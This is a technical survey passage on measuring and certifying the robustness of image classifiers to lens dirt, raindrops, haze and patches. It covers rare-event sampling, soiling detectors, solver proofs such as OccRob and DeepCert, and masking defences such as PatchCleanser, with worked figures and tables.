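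Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, divide a rare event into a series of more common ones. Applied to drops, their method would start with, say, 1,000 random arrangements and keep the 100 with the lowest margins. It copies these until there are 1,000 again, then moves the drops in each copy by small random steps. It rejects any step that raises the margin above the current limit, and rejects some others so that the arrangements keep the frequencies of the simulator. Then it again keeps the lowest tenth, and so on until the limit reaches zero. Suppose the limits are 4.1, 2.3 and 0.8, and 30 per cent of the final 1,000 arrangements change the label. The estimated rate is

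0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003

or three in 10,000. The method also produces examples of the harmful arrangements, which a developer can inspect.

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other programs had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 safety properties. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling with ten billion draws missed the eight rarest. They also added random noise to every pixel of images from three collections of small images, and splitting's estimates agreed with those from plain sampling wherever plain sampling was feasible. On a network with about two million weights, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes, while five million plain draws took about an hour.

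Whether splitting takes fewer runs of the classifier than plain sampling depends on how rare label changes are. On the larger network, Webb and colleagues used 300 samples with up to 2,000 moves each, or up to 600,000 runs at every level. For a change that occurs once in 1,000 draws, plain sampling takes fewer runs, at 100,000. A few dozen drops in arbitrary positions often change the label far more frequently than that, so splitting would mainly be useful for robust images with a few small drops.

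Drops should be easier to handle than noise in one way, because they have fewer numbers to vary. Twenty drops, each described by two coordinates and a radius, have 60, whereas a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072, and Webb and colleagues needed more moves for images of this size than for smaller ones. But splitting works best when the margin falls gradually towards the harmful arrangements. If the margin is 5 almost everywhere and falls to −1 only when a drop hits one small spot, arrangements with slightly lower margins don't lead the method to that spot. To avoid running forever, the method stops and returns zero once the estimate is below a chosen minimum, so a result of zero doesn't prove that no harmful arrangement exists.

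Even where failures are common, splitting can give a wrong rate. Wang and colleagues tested a traditional version on 100 images of handwritten digits. A million random alterations of each image gave an average error rate of 0.40 per cent, but the traditional method estimated 0.96 per cent. They attribute this to badly chosen limits. Their own method, SCARCE, replaces the margin with a learned measure of how close an image is to known failures, and its average estimates were between 0.402 and 0.403 per cent. SCARCE needs known failures to learn from. Plain sampling can easily measure a rate of 0.4 per cent, so the test doesn't show how accurate SCARCE is for rare failures.

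With probability at least 1 − δ, SCARCE's estimate is at most 1/δ times the true rate, or 20 times for δ = 0.05. This guarantee limits only overestimates. Showing that drops rarely change a label requires a limit on underestimates, which the simple binomial bound provides.

Another option is importance sampling, which draws more often near known failures and gives those draws less weight to compensate. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) tried it on a digit classifier given slightly noisy images. The method needs a list of the most likely points in the failure region, but there were so many that the researchers stopped the search early. If the list leaves out an important group of failures, the estimate can be far too low without any sign of a problem.

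### Warnings when no clean image exists

A camera in use can check for dirt on its lens, even though it has no clean version of the same scene for comparison. This is useful to car makers because a soiling detector can start a cleaning system. *SoilingNet* (2019) describes two other uses, which are lowering the confidence of recognition programs and choosing a suitable method of image restoration. The crudest response to dirt is to switch off all recognition. If the detector also locates the dirt, the car can keep using the clean parts of the picture. *Let's Get Dirty* (2019) therefore treats soiling detection as a complement to networks that tolerate dirt, since each can help where the other fails.

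*TiledSoilingNet* (2020) divides the picture into tiles and estimates how much of each is soiled. More recent detectors classify every pixel. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) compared nine such networks on WoodScape's 5,000 public soiling images, which come from car cameras and have pixels labelled clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. The best network labelled 94.0 per cent of the pixels correctly, compared with a published 87.4 per cent for *TiledSoilingNet*. The older detector used a much larger, unpublished version of the collection, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. A program that labelled every pixel in the public images "clear" would be right about 39 per cent of the time.

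Beránek and colleagues also found faults in the data. The images come in series of seven or eight frames from the same scene, and the original split put frames from the same series in both the training and test sets. They put each series in only one set, which left 497 test images from perhaps 60 to 70 scenes. They counted 685 images with clearly wrong labels, 519 with ambiguous ones and about 1,375 with inconsistent ones. They cleaned the training data but kept a single test set for all comparisons, so the 94 per cent probably includes some agreement with wrong labels.

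Part of the difficulty is that dirt and water do not always fit these classes. *WoodScape* (2019) notes that water, though normally transparent, often produces opaque regions in the image. Whether a region is transparent or opaque affects a classifier more than which substance caused it.

A fixed camera has an advantage because it can store an earlier clean view. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) uses such a reference to detect covered lenses and changes in lighting, and evaluates detectors at a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent. The method cannot recognise objects, so something that comes close to the lens remains ambiguous. A car camera's view changes every second, so a detector can use only what stays the same, such as a speck that stays in place while the road moves past.

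None of these accuracy figures measures whether the detector predicts classification errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 photographs show dirt, and the dirt changes the label in 20 of them. A perfect dirt detector would flag all 200 and so catch all 20 changes, but 90 per cent of its warnings would be unnecessary. It would also miss every error in photographs taken through a clean lens. Estimating how much of the picture is covered, as Gijzen and colleagues did for cars, would help to distinguish small specks from large splashes, but it would not show whether a small drop hides the one digit that distinguishes two signs.

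When dirt stays on the lens, a system that detects it could estimate how many labels it will change by copying the detected pattern onto stored clean photographs of road signs, running the classifier on them and counting the changed labels. A pattern that changes 2 per cent of the labels could be left until the next cleaning, but one that changes 30 per cent would need to be removed sooner. The method would need the opacity and appearance of the dirt, and detectors such as those of Beránek and colleagues supply only a class for each pixel. A tester would therefore first have to check, on photographs taken through real dirt, that the copied pattern changes about the right number of labels.

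### Classifier confidence as a warning

Without an extra network, a system can withhold any label to which the classifier assigns a probability below a threshold, such as 60 per cent. That threshold would have stopped four of the five errors that Liu and colleagues published from their test with real drops. Five selected errors can't show how many errors the rule would catch in general or how many correct labels it would withhold.

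Confidence alone is probably not enough to predict which occlusions will change the label. Qiu and colleagues cite a digit classifier that could be 91 per cent confident about an image of pure noise. *TRIM* (2026), which monitors programs that locate objects in three dimensions, notes that these programs are known to make confident errors, and that a missed object may leave no prediction to check. An image classifier always gives a label, so the second problem doesn't arise in the same form. But it can still make confident errors, especially when a drop adds false evidence for another class. If a drop changes the scores from 5 for "bus" and 3 for "lorry" to 3 and 6, the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label than it was in the right one.

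Other warning signals come from inside the network. *TRIM* describes a method that records the usual values in several layers for each class and raises an alarm when a new image produces unusual ones. This can detect an unfamiliar drop even when the network's confidence is high. However, like a dirt detector, the alarm can also go off for images that the network still labels correctly. It can also miss raindrops that look familiar but hide an important detail, because they may not produce unusual values.

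Some methods predict accuracy for a whole group of images. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) separates methods that describe the input, those that judge the current prediction and those that estimate expected performance. AutoEval and ATC are of the third kind. AutoEval learns from many artificially altered image sets to predict accuracy from the feature statistics of an unlabelled set. ATC predicts it from the share of images whose confidence passes a threshold. An operator might learn from either method that a classifier is now right on about 70 per cent of images from a wet camera. That could be enough to justify cleaning the camera, but the estimate would not identify which labels are wrong.

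### Scoring a predictor

A predictor of label changes should be tested on actual label changes, but many common scores for saliency maps don't do this. The deletion test, for example, removes pixels in order of their importance on the map and measures how quickly the class probability falls. The insertion test adds them to an empty image and measures how quickly it rises. Both tests replace pixels with artificial values and average over all amounts of removal, so a map can score well without predicting the effect of a single raindrop. Qiu and colleagues also found that unfamiliar images bias this kind of test, just as they bias the maps.

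A direct test needs pairs of images, with and without an occluder. For each pair, the tester records the predicted risk of a label change and whether the label changed. One useful score compares a randomly chosen occlusion that changed the label with a randomly chosen one that did not. The score is the chance that the predictor gave the first a higher risk, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 50 per cent on average, and perfect ranking scores 100 per cent.

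Coverage alone can achieve a surprisingly high score. Suppose half the test occlusions cover 2 per cent of the image and change 5 per cent of the labels, while the other half cover 40 per cent and change 60 per cent. A predictor that knows only the coverage scores 81 per cent. A complicated method that scores 82 per cent on the same test has learned almost nothing about position or appearance. The tester should therefore report the coverage-only score alongside the method's, and also compare occlusions of equal coverage, where the coverage-only predictor scores just 50 per cent. Guesmi and colleagues found large differences between arrangements of drops, which suggests that there is still much to predict when coverage is equal, though they did not confirm that the arrangements had equal coverage.

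Ranking is not enough if a system has to decide when to withhold a label. The predicted risks must also have the right size, so that about 20 per cent of the occlusions with a predicted risk of 20 per cent really change the label. The Brier score checks this together with the ranking:

B = (1/n) Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here qᵢ is the predicted risk, and yᵢ is 1 if the label changed and 0 if not. A lower score is better. If 10 per cent of occlusions change the label, a predictor that always gives 10 per cent scores 0.09, so a useful predictor must score lower.

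The predictor should be tested on occluders that were not in its training data. If the same lens stains appear in both training and test photographs, the predictor may score well by matching each stain to the harm it did in training. The dirt pictures that Atif and colleagues reused and the original split of WoodScape show how easy this mistake is to make. Moving a familiar drop to a new position is the mildest test, and drops of new shapes are harder. For a camera outdoors, the most important test is on real drops after training on simulated ones. A run-time monitor should also be tested on many clean photographs, in roughly the proportion it will meet in use, because even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false warnings than correct ones.

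## Proving that no position of an occluder changes the label

Counting label changes under random drops can show that harmful positions are rare, but not that there are none. A certificate has to cover every occluder in a stated set, which takes only a few hundred runs of the classifier for the simplest sets.

### Trying every position

A patch of 5 × 5 pixels fits into a 28 × 28 image at 24 × 24 = 576 whole-pixel positions. If the patch is always black, running the classifier on all 576 occluded images shows whether any position changes the label. At 1,000 images per second, this takes about half a second. The method works for any classifier because it uses only the labels. If the patch can have a single grey level chosen from 256, there are 147,456 images, and checking them all still takes only about two and a half minutes.

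Enumeration is infeasible when each pixel of the patch can have its own grey level, because a 25-pixel patch then has 256²⁵, or about 10⁶⁰, possible appearances. Several occluders together also have too many arrangements to test, as in the search for harmful drops.

Fractional positions cannot all be tested, because the edge of a drop can fall anywhere between two pixels. Testing every tenth of a pixel takes 53,361 runs and still leaves gaps. Closing the gaps requires a proven limit on how fast the margin can change as the patch moves. Suppose the margin changes by at most 2 units per pixel of horizontal or vertical movement. Every position is within 0.05 pixels of a tested one in each direction, so its margin differs from the tested one by at most 0.2. If all the tested margins are above 0.2, the label stays the same at every position. However, the limits that one can prove for neural networks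 are often much larger than the real rate of change, so the steps have to be impractically small.

### Haze as a single unknown

A haze test in *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) revealed an error in such a gap. The paper models haze as x' = (1 − ε)·x + ε·C, which is the blending rule with the same opacity ε at every pixel and a fixed haze colour C. To find the thinnest haze that changes a label, the program first tests ε = 0.5, then keeps halving the interval between a haze level that leaves the label unchanged and one that changes it.

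For one CIFAR-10 picture of a truck, this search put the limit at 0.365, where the network labelled the picture "bird". But the network also mislabelled it in thinner haze, as "automobile" at 0.0723, 0.1 and 0.15, before the label returned to "truck" at 0.18. The search must have found the correct label at 0.25 and so never tested haze thinner than that.

Paterson and colleagues found the earlier error with Marabou, a solver for neural networks. They gave it four kinds of condition: ε lies between 0 and a chosen maximum, every pixel follows the haze formula, the network's equations determine the scores from the pixels, and some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. If no value of ε satisfies all the conditions, the label stays correct at every level of haze up to the maximum. Otherwise, the solver returns a value of ε that gives a wrong label.

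The difficult part is the network's ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Each unit has two cases, depending on whether its input is positive or negative. Once the case is known for every unit, all the conditions are linear and easy to check. But 600 units have up to 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations of cases, so the solver has to rule out most of them by calculating which values each unit can take.

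DeepCert also covers contrast and blur, but Paterson and colleagues tested these without verifying them. The solver can't handle blur because its weights depend on ε through an exponential function. Their contrast formula, (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε) clipped to [0, 1], isn't linear in ε either, but substituting t = 1/(1 − ε) turns the unclipped part into 0.5 + t·(x − 0.5), which is linear in t. ReLU units can do the clipping, so a solver could handle contrast too.

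The solver and the search agreed on all 30 road signs that Paterson and colleagues checked, which suggests that gaps like the one for the truck are uncommon. Tolerance to faint noise was again a poor guide to tolerance to haze. For one 70 km/h sign, the smallest harmful noise was 0.002 for the first of two small networks and 0.006 for the second, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the first network tolerated more haze, keeping the correct label up to a level of 0.623, compared with 0.525 for the second.

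The same method would work for a drop that covers part of the picture. If the drop's position, shape and appearance o are fixed and its opacity map a is multiplied by a strength ε, each pixel becomes x + ε·a·(o − x), which is again linear in ε. One query would then prove that this drop does not change the label at any strength. Paterson and colleagues left raindrops on a lens to future work.

### Turning the occluder into layers

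Guo and colleagues' tool, OccRob, treats the position of a rectangular patch as an unknown, so the patch's top left corner can lie anywhere within the image, including at fractional positions. The patch can hang over the edge, so a 28 × 28 image has 784 whole-pixel positions instead of 576. They describe an earlier method, Semantify-NN, that also put extra layers in front of a network but handled only patches of one colour at whole-pixel positions.

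OccRob's extra layers turn a position into an occluded image. Let a be the row where the patch begins, b the column, h its height and w its width. For every row i, the first layer calculates

max(0, a − i) and max(0, i + 1 − a − h)

which are positive when the row lies above or below the patch. The second layer subtracts both from 1 and replaces negative results with zero. This gives a row factor rᵢ, which is 1 for a fully covered row and 0 for an uncovered one. The columns get factors cⱼ in the same way. The third and fourth layers then calculate

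sᵢⱼ = max(0, rᵢ + cⱼ − 1) and x'ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + sᵢⱼ·(μ − xᵢⱼ)

where μ is the colour of the patch. The last step is the blending rule again, with sᵢⱼ as the opacity.

Guo and colleagues give an example with a 2 × 2 image and a one-pixel black patch. The image is [0.4, 0.6, 0.55, 0.72], read row by row.

| | Patch at row 1, column 2 | Patch half a pixel lower |
|---|---|---|
| Row factors | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
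| Column factors | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Opacities | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| Occluded image | 0.4, 0, 0.55, 0.72 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.55, 0.36 |

Moving a one-pixel patch half a pixel in both directions makes it disappear, because every row and column factor is then 0.5 and every opacity is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. A real patch would cover a quarter of each pixel it touches. Multiplying the factors would give this value, but the solver can't multiply two unknowns. For larger patches the error affects only the corners, so a 5 × 5 patch at such a position has a total opacity of 24 instead of 25. A proof by OccRob therefore applies to patches with slightly weakened corners.

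In multiform occlusion, each pixel of the patch changes by its own unknown amount between −ε and ε, and the added layers need two more units per image pixel. A change of 0.1 makes the covered pixel in the example 0.7, and a change of −0.1 makes it 0.5.

The added layers and the classifier form one larger network, and Marabou checks whether any position and colouring in the allowed range gives another class at least the same score as the original one. OccRob splits the range of positions into smaller rectangles and checks each wrong class separately, starting with the one that scored highest on the clean image. It can stop as soon as a query turns up a harmful occlusion. In a test on road signs, splitting the positions made OccRob up to 8 times faster when the network was robust and up to 24 times faster when it was not. Sorting the classes made it up to 5 times faster when the network was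 not robust.

Splitting the positions helps so much because it leaves the solver with few uncertain units. For a 28 × 28 image and a patch of one colour, the first three added layers have 952 ReLU units, more than the 600 in one of the classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested. But if the patch's top left corner can move only within a square one pixel wide, the solver can work out in advance whether each added unit is positive or zero, except for the units for the patch's four corner pixels.

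### What OccRob proved

Guo and colleagues tested multiform patches on two collections, one of handwritten digits and one of German road signs, using the first 30 images from each. The digit classifier had 600 ReLU units and the sign classifier had 343. The table shows some of the results, with the bound ε on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Patch | Bound ε | Digits not robust (of 30) | Seconds per robust digit | Digit queries timed out (%) | Signs not robust (of 21) | Seconds per robust sign |
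|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.05 | 2 | 120 | 0 | 8 | 104 |
| 2 × 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 122 | 0 | 10 | 114 |
| 2 × 2 | 0.40 | 6 | 127 | 0 | 14 | 115 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 123 | 0 | 9 | 124 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.20 | 10 | 180 | 3.3 | 16 | 127 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.40 | 22 | 340 | 7.3 | 19 | 169 |

The published results for signs add up to 21 images instead of 30. Perhaps the network mislabelled the other nine even without a patch, but Guo and colleagues don't explain the difference.

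These classifiers are fragile. For two of the digits, changing four pixels by at most 0.05, or about 13 of 255 grey levels, was enough to change the label. Finding a harmful patch was faster than proving that none existed, taking 12 to 97 seconds on average for digits and about 23 to 32 seconds for signs.

The results with larger bounds cover some real drops, even though the patches are rectangular. By the blending rule, a drop with opacity a can't change a pixel by more than a. If no patch of 5 × 5 pixels with a bound of 0.40 changes the label, no single drop of that size or smaller with an opacity of at most 0.4 can change it, whatever the drop's outline, colour or blur. Eight of the 30 digits passed this test. Thick mud, with an opacity close to 1, would need a bound close to 1, which Guo and colleagues did not try.

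The timeouts cast some doubt on those eight. Each query had a limit of 60 seconds, and 7.3 per cent of the queries reached it in the hardest test on digits. A single unanswered query leaves an image undecided unless another query finds a harmful patch. The eight are therefore proved only if all the timeouts belong to the 22 digits that failed. Guo and colleagues don't confirm this, and their results have no category for undecided images.

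They also compared OccRob with a direct translation of the problem into solver conditions, using patches of a single colour. For a 5 × 5 patch on the classifier with 600 units, OccRob took 113 seconds on average and the direct translation took 803. On the largest classifiers, the direct translation reached the time limit, while OccRob took 265 seconds for digits and 119 for signs with the same patch. Trying a patch of one fixed colour at all 784 whole-pixel positions takes less than a second, so nearly all of the solver's time is spent covering the fractional positions.

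The classifiers in these experiments had between 70 and about 1,300 ReLU units, and none was convolutional. ResNet-50's first layer alone has about 800,000 for a 224 × 224 image. OccRob's added layers work with any network, but its solver would have to be far faster to handle one that large.

### How hard the problem is in theory

A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with that property. No known method solves such problems quickly in all cases. Here, a solution is an occlusion that changes the label, and running the classifier once is enough to check it.

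Guo and colleagues claim to prove that verifying robustness to occlusion is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even when the patch has only one colour. Their published argument has a gap, because it shows that their problem is a special case of a known NP-complete problem, and special cases of hard problems can be easy. For example, if the colour is fixed and the patch can only move by whole pixels, checking every position solves the problem quickly. If the claim is true for a fixed colour, the difficulty must come from fractional positions. That is plausible, because the digits of a single fractional number can encode many yes-or-no choices that a deep network could extract.

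In *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Goyal and Dutta (2026) study networks whose units output only −1 or +1. They prove that finding a harmful patch is NP-complete if every pixel in the patch can vary separately. Their proof starts from the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Each pixel represents one variable, with values above 127.5 meaning true, and the network evaluates the formula. The original image has the label −1, so a harmful patch exists exactly when some choice of values satisfies the formula.

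In this proof, the patch covers the entire image. Adding pixels that the network ignores extends the argument to a patch that covers half the image, but not to a patch of fixed size in an ever larger image. Each first-layer unit divides the possible pixel values in two, and the label can change only when the values cross one of these boundaries. With two free pixels and 100 first-layer units, the boundaries create at most 5,051 regions to test. With 25 free pixels, they can create more than 10²³, so testing every region for a 5 × 5 patch is impractical, even though the number of regions grows only polynomially with the number of units.

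Goyal and Dutta give a fast algorithm for a patch of a single unknown colour c. At a fixed position, the input to each first-layer unit is m·c + q, where m and q are constants. The unit switches between −1 and +1 at the breakpoint c = −q/m. Later layers depend only on the first layer's outputs, so their outputs can change only at these breakpoints. The algorithm sorts the breakpoints, tests one colour from each interval between them and repeats this for every position.

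The published example has a 3 × 2 image whose last four pixels lie under a patch of colour c. The two first-layer units receive 2c + 2 and 2c + 3, so the breakpoints are −1 and −1.5. Recalculating from the published weights gives class 3 for colours below −1.5, class 1 from −1.5 up to −1, and class 3 again from −1 upwards. The published table differs because it contains arithmetic errors. Testing only c = −2 and c = 0 would miss the interval where the label changes. Ordinary pixel values are never negative, so they all fall in one interval and the label does not change.

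The published running time multiplies the widths of all the layers, which would grow exponentially with the network's depth. This also looks like a slip, since one run of a network takes time proportional only to the sum of the products of neighbouring widths. The algorithm is therefore as fast as Goyal and Dutta claim, but not always faster than enumeration. A network with 500 first-layer units needs up to 501 tests per position, while enumeration has only 256 possible colours to try in an ordinary grey image.

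The algorithm doesn't apply directly to ReLU networks. A ReLU unit outputs a value that keeps changing with c, so units in later layers can have breakpoints of their own, and the number of breakpoints can grow rapidly with depth.

### Bounding the pixel values at each position

A faster but less exact approach is to enumerate the positions and calculate bounds for the free pixels. For each position, the program works layer by layer up to the scores, computing an interval for each unit that contains every value the unit could take. If the lowest margin the intervals allow is above zero, the patch cannot change the label from that position. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the intervals may be wider than necessary.

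Suppose a single covered pixel has an unknown value p between 0 and 1. Two units calculate u = max(0, 2p − 1) and v = max(0, 1 − 2p), and the margin is 3 − 2u − 2v. Both u and v lie between 0 and 1, so interval bounds give a minimum margin of −1. But u and v are never positive at the same time, so the true minimum is 1 and the label never changes. Calculating the bounds separately for p below and above 0.5 would prove this, but it requires a second calculation, and an exact solver makes many such splits.

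Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, use bounds of this kind. A 2 × 2 patch on a 28 × 28 image gives 729 queries, one per position. Most of their results are for changes to a few scattered pixels, but they show how much the bounding method matters. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, simple intervals proved 13.0 per cent of the queries, while DeepZ, which also tracks some relations between units, proved 54.3 per cent. Neither method can prove anything false, so at least 41 per cent of all the queries were provable but simple intervals missed them.

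Training also has a large effect. The two methods proved 98.9 and 97.6 per cent of the queries on a CIFAR-10 network trained specifically to make proofs about patches possible. These are percentages of queries rather than images, and an image is certified only if it has proofs for all 729 patch positions.

Das and colleagues used DeepZ to run 750,000 queries on the normally trained network in about 85 minutes, or roughly 7 milliseconds each. At that rate, checking 729 patch positions would take five seconds. Their networks had between 1,400 and 8,448 units, up to six times as many as those of Guo and colleagues, though they also used a powerful graphics processor.

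Neighbouring patch positions often lead to similar intervals after a few layers, so one proof can sometimes serve for several positions. The program stores a set of intervals at layer k from which it has already proved the label. If the intervals for a new position lie inside the stored ones, it can skip the remaining layers. Das and colleagues give a formula for the speed-up, which in simplified form is

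S = 1 / (1 + g − ρ·(L − k)/L)

where L is the number of layers, ρ is the share of queries that fit inside a stored set, and g is the extra cost of making and checking these sets, as a share of the original time. With seven layers, sets stored at layer 2, ρ = 0.8 and g = 0.1, verification is 1.9 times as fast. If nothing fits, it is 9 per cent slower.

In their tests with scattered pixels, the largest speed-up was 2.1 times, on a digit network trained for patch proofs. On the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, hardly any queries fitted a shared proof and there was no speed-up. Das and colleagues report similar trends for patches. Sharing proofs may therefore speed up certification for networks that are already easy to verify, but it does little for others.

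### Regions that are enough whatever covers the rest

A proof can also start from the pixels that must stay visible. Carter and colleagues looked for small sets of pixels that keep the label when all the others are set to an average value. A stricter requirement is that the label stays the same whatever values the other pixels take. If a set meets this requirement, no occluder that leaves it uncovered can change the label, regardless of the occluder's shape, colour or optics, and the same proof covers one drop or twenty.

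A solver can find such a region by trying to free each pixel in turn. It checks whether the label could change if that pixel and all those freed earlier took any values. If not, the pixel stays free; otherwise it becomes part of the region. A 28 × 28 image takes 784 queries, and at the end no other pixel can be freed.

The result depends on the order in which the pixels are freed. In the earlier example of a network that can recognise a stop sign by either its letters or its outline, freeing the outline first leaves the letters as the region, and vice versa. A drop that touches the region may therefore be harmless, but the proof doesn't cover it.

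The number of positions the proof covers depends on the region's layout as well as its size. Suppose the region contains 81 pixels, about a tenth of a 28 × 28 image. If they form a 9 × 9 square in the middle, a 5 × 5 patch misses the square at 407 of its 576 positions, and all of these are safe. If the 81 pixels are instead spread evenly over the image, every patch touches at least one of them and the proof covers no positions.

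The second layout may be closer to what a fragile network would give. The region has to include at least one pixel from every patch that can change the label. Guo and colleagues found such a patch for 22 of the 30 digits at their largest size and bound. Letting every pixel take any value is a much harder test, and it allows many colourings that no drop could produce.

### Larger networks

Solvers can handle much larger networks when the occlusion has only a few unknowns. In *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024) verified a network based on ResNet-18 that has about 12 million weights and takes images of 256 × 256 pixels. The network locates 23 fixed points on a parked aircraft rather than classifying objects, but they treated each possible location as a class, so the proof works as it would for a classifier.

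They began with a clean image X₀ and made up to four occluded versions of it, X₁ to X₄. The proof covers every blend

X = α₀X₀ + α₁X₁ + … + α₄X₄

in which the weights α are not negative and add up to 1. There are only four independent unknowns, however many pixels the image has. In the test with ResNet-18, each occluded version contained one 3 × 3 block of random values. With the blocks away from the aircraft, verification took 314 seconds on average and succeeded for 93.5 per cent of the images. With the blocks over the points that the network has to find, it took 1,572 seconds and succeeded for 94.0 per cent.

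Larger occluders were harder to verify. Luo and colleagues pasted pictures of people and vehicles onto the images and used a smaller network with about 657,000 weights. When the pasted objects overlapped the aircraft, the success rate was 74.1 per cent with two occluded versions and 50.4 per cent with four. With a stricter limit on the error in the aircraft's estimated position, these rates fell to 42.2 and 28.0 per cent. The network doesn't necessarily fail on an image without a proof, because the method for setting the limits was cautious.

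The blends don't include every image a moving occluder can produce. An equal blend of a block on the left and a block on the right shows two half-transparent blocks, not one block in the middle. Two fully opaque blocks can't appear together either, since the weights add up to 1.

Blends are more useful when the positions are next to each other. If a block of one colour moves by half a pixel, its edges become half transparent, exactly as in an equal blend of the two neighbouring whole-pixel positions. Blends of four neighbouring positions therefore cover every fractional position between them, including the corners that OccRob weakens. To cover all positions of a 3 × 3 block in a 256 × 256 image, the solver would have to verify 253² = 64,009 groups of four. If each took 314 seconds, certifying one image would take about 233 days.

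## Certificates for large networks by masking the image

Solver proofs about moving patches have mostly been limited to small networks, because the solver has to account for every unit. Defences against malicious patches, such as printed stickers designed to mislead a classifier, can be used to certify networks of any size. They run the classifier on many partly masked versions of the image and combine the resulting labels, and the proofs use only those labels. The defences assume a maximum patch size but nothing about the pattern, so the proofs also apply to a raindrop of the same size.

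### Voting over bands

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, show the classifier one vertical band of the image at a time and mask everything else. A 224-pixel-wide image has 224 bands, one starting at each column, and bands that run past the right edge wrap around to the left. The classifier labels each band, and the most common label is the final prediction.

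An occluder can change a band's vote only if it touches the band. Suppose the occluder is m pixels wide and starts at column i, and the bands are s pixels wide. A band starting at column x touches the occluder if

i − s + 1 ≤ x ≤ i + m − 1

which holds for m + s − 1 values of x. An occluder 32 pixels wide therefore touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands of width 19.

At worst, every touched band switches from the winning class to its nearest rival. Each switch moves one vote from the winner to the rival, so 50 switches reduce the lead by 100. If "bus" has 150 votes and "lorry" 40, the worst result is 100 to 90 and the label stays the same. If the votes are 140 and 45, the result could be 90 to 95, so there is no certificate. The condition can be stricter than necessary, since some touched bands may already have voted for "lorry".

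Levine and Feizi certified 13.9 per cent of ImageNet test images against patches of 42 × 42 pixels, with a clean accuracy of 44.6 per cent. Their base classifier, a ResNet-50, often couldn't recognise an object from a narrow band of the image. In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) replaced the ResNet-50 with vision transformers, which coped better with missing patches in the experiments described earlier. For patches of 32 × 32 pixels, certified accuracy was 18.3 per cent with ResNet-50 and 38.3 per cent with the larger transformer ViT-B.

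Transformers also save time because they can skip patches that are fully masked. A 19-pixel band touches only two or three of the 14 columns of patches in a 224-pixel image. Salman and colleagues saved more time by using only every tenth band, which lowered ViT-B's certified accuracy by 1.4 points.

### Double masking

Band voting requires the classifier to recognise objects from about a twelfth of the image. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, do the reverse and hide only a small part at a time. They need a set of masks such that at least one completely hides the occluder, wherever it is. For an image n pixels wide, an occluder p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, the spacing s and mask width m are

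s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the spacing is 33 and the masks are 64 pixels wide. They start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. An occluder starting anywhere from column 0 to 32 fits inside the first mask, one starting from column 33 to 65 fits inside the next, and so on. Using the same positions for the rows gives 6 × 6 = 36 square masks.

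To classify an image, the program applies each of the 36 masks separately and labels each masked image. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose label differs from the most common one and adds every mask in the set to it in turn. If all these two-mask images get the same label as that mask alone, the program outputs that label. If no mask passes this test, it outputs the most common label from the first round.

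Suppose a drop makes a classifier read an 80 sign as 30, and only one of the 36 masks hides the drop. The classifier reads "80" with that mask and "30" with each of the other 35. It still reads "80" when any second mask is added to the one over the drop, so the program outputs "80".

The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. Now put any occluder of the permitted size into the image. Some mask M hides it completely, so the image under M is identical to the clean image under M. The program can't output a wrong label in any of the three possible ways:

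- If all 36 labels agree, they are correct, because M gives the correct label.
- If a mask passes the second round, its label is correct, because one of the images in that round also has M on it.
- If no mask passes and the most common label is wrong, M must have been among the masks that disagreed. But M would then have passed the second round, which is a contradiction.

Checking an image takes 666 runs of the network, 36 with single masks and 36 × 35/2 = 630 with pairs of different masks. The certificate applies to the output of the whole procedure, so the camera system has to use double masking too. The network alone may still misclassify the image with the drop.

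The check also needs a clean image and its true label. Certified accuracy therefore describes a test set, and Xiang and colleagues do not claim to guarantee the label of a new image. If a photograph already contains a drop, checking it under all pairs of masks does not show what the label would have been without the drop. *MRCert* (2026) addresses certifying images that already contain a patch.

### Accuracy and cost on ImageNet

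The table compares the two methods for a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, or 2 per cent of the image. Cost is the time taken to classify an image, divided by the time the same kind of network takes without a defence.

| Method and network | Bands or masks | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band voting, ResNet-50 | 224 bands, 19 pixels wide | 51.5 | 18.3 | 223 |
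| Band voting, ViT-B | 224 bands, 19 pixels wide | 69.3 | 38.3 | 33 |
| Band voting, ViT-B | 224 bands, 37 pixels wide | 73.2 | 38.2 | 62 |
| Band voting, ViT-B | every tenth band, 19 pixels wide | 68.3 | 36.9 | 3.4 |
| Double masking, ResNet-50 | 36 masks | 81.6 | 53.0 | 44 |
| Double masking, ViT-B | 36 masks | 83.9 | 62.1 | 40 |
| Double masking, ViT-B | 4 masks | 82.7 | 44.3 | 4.7 |
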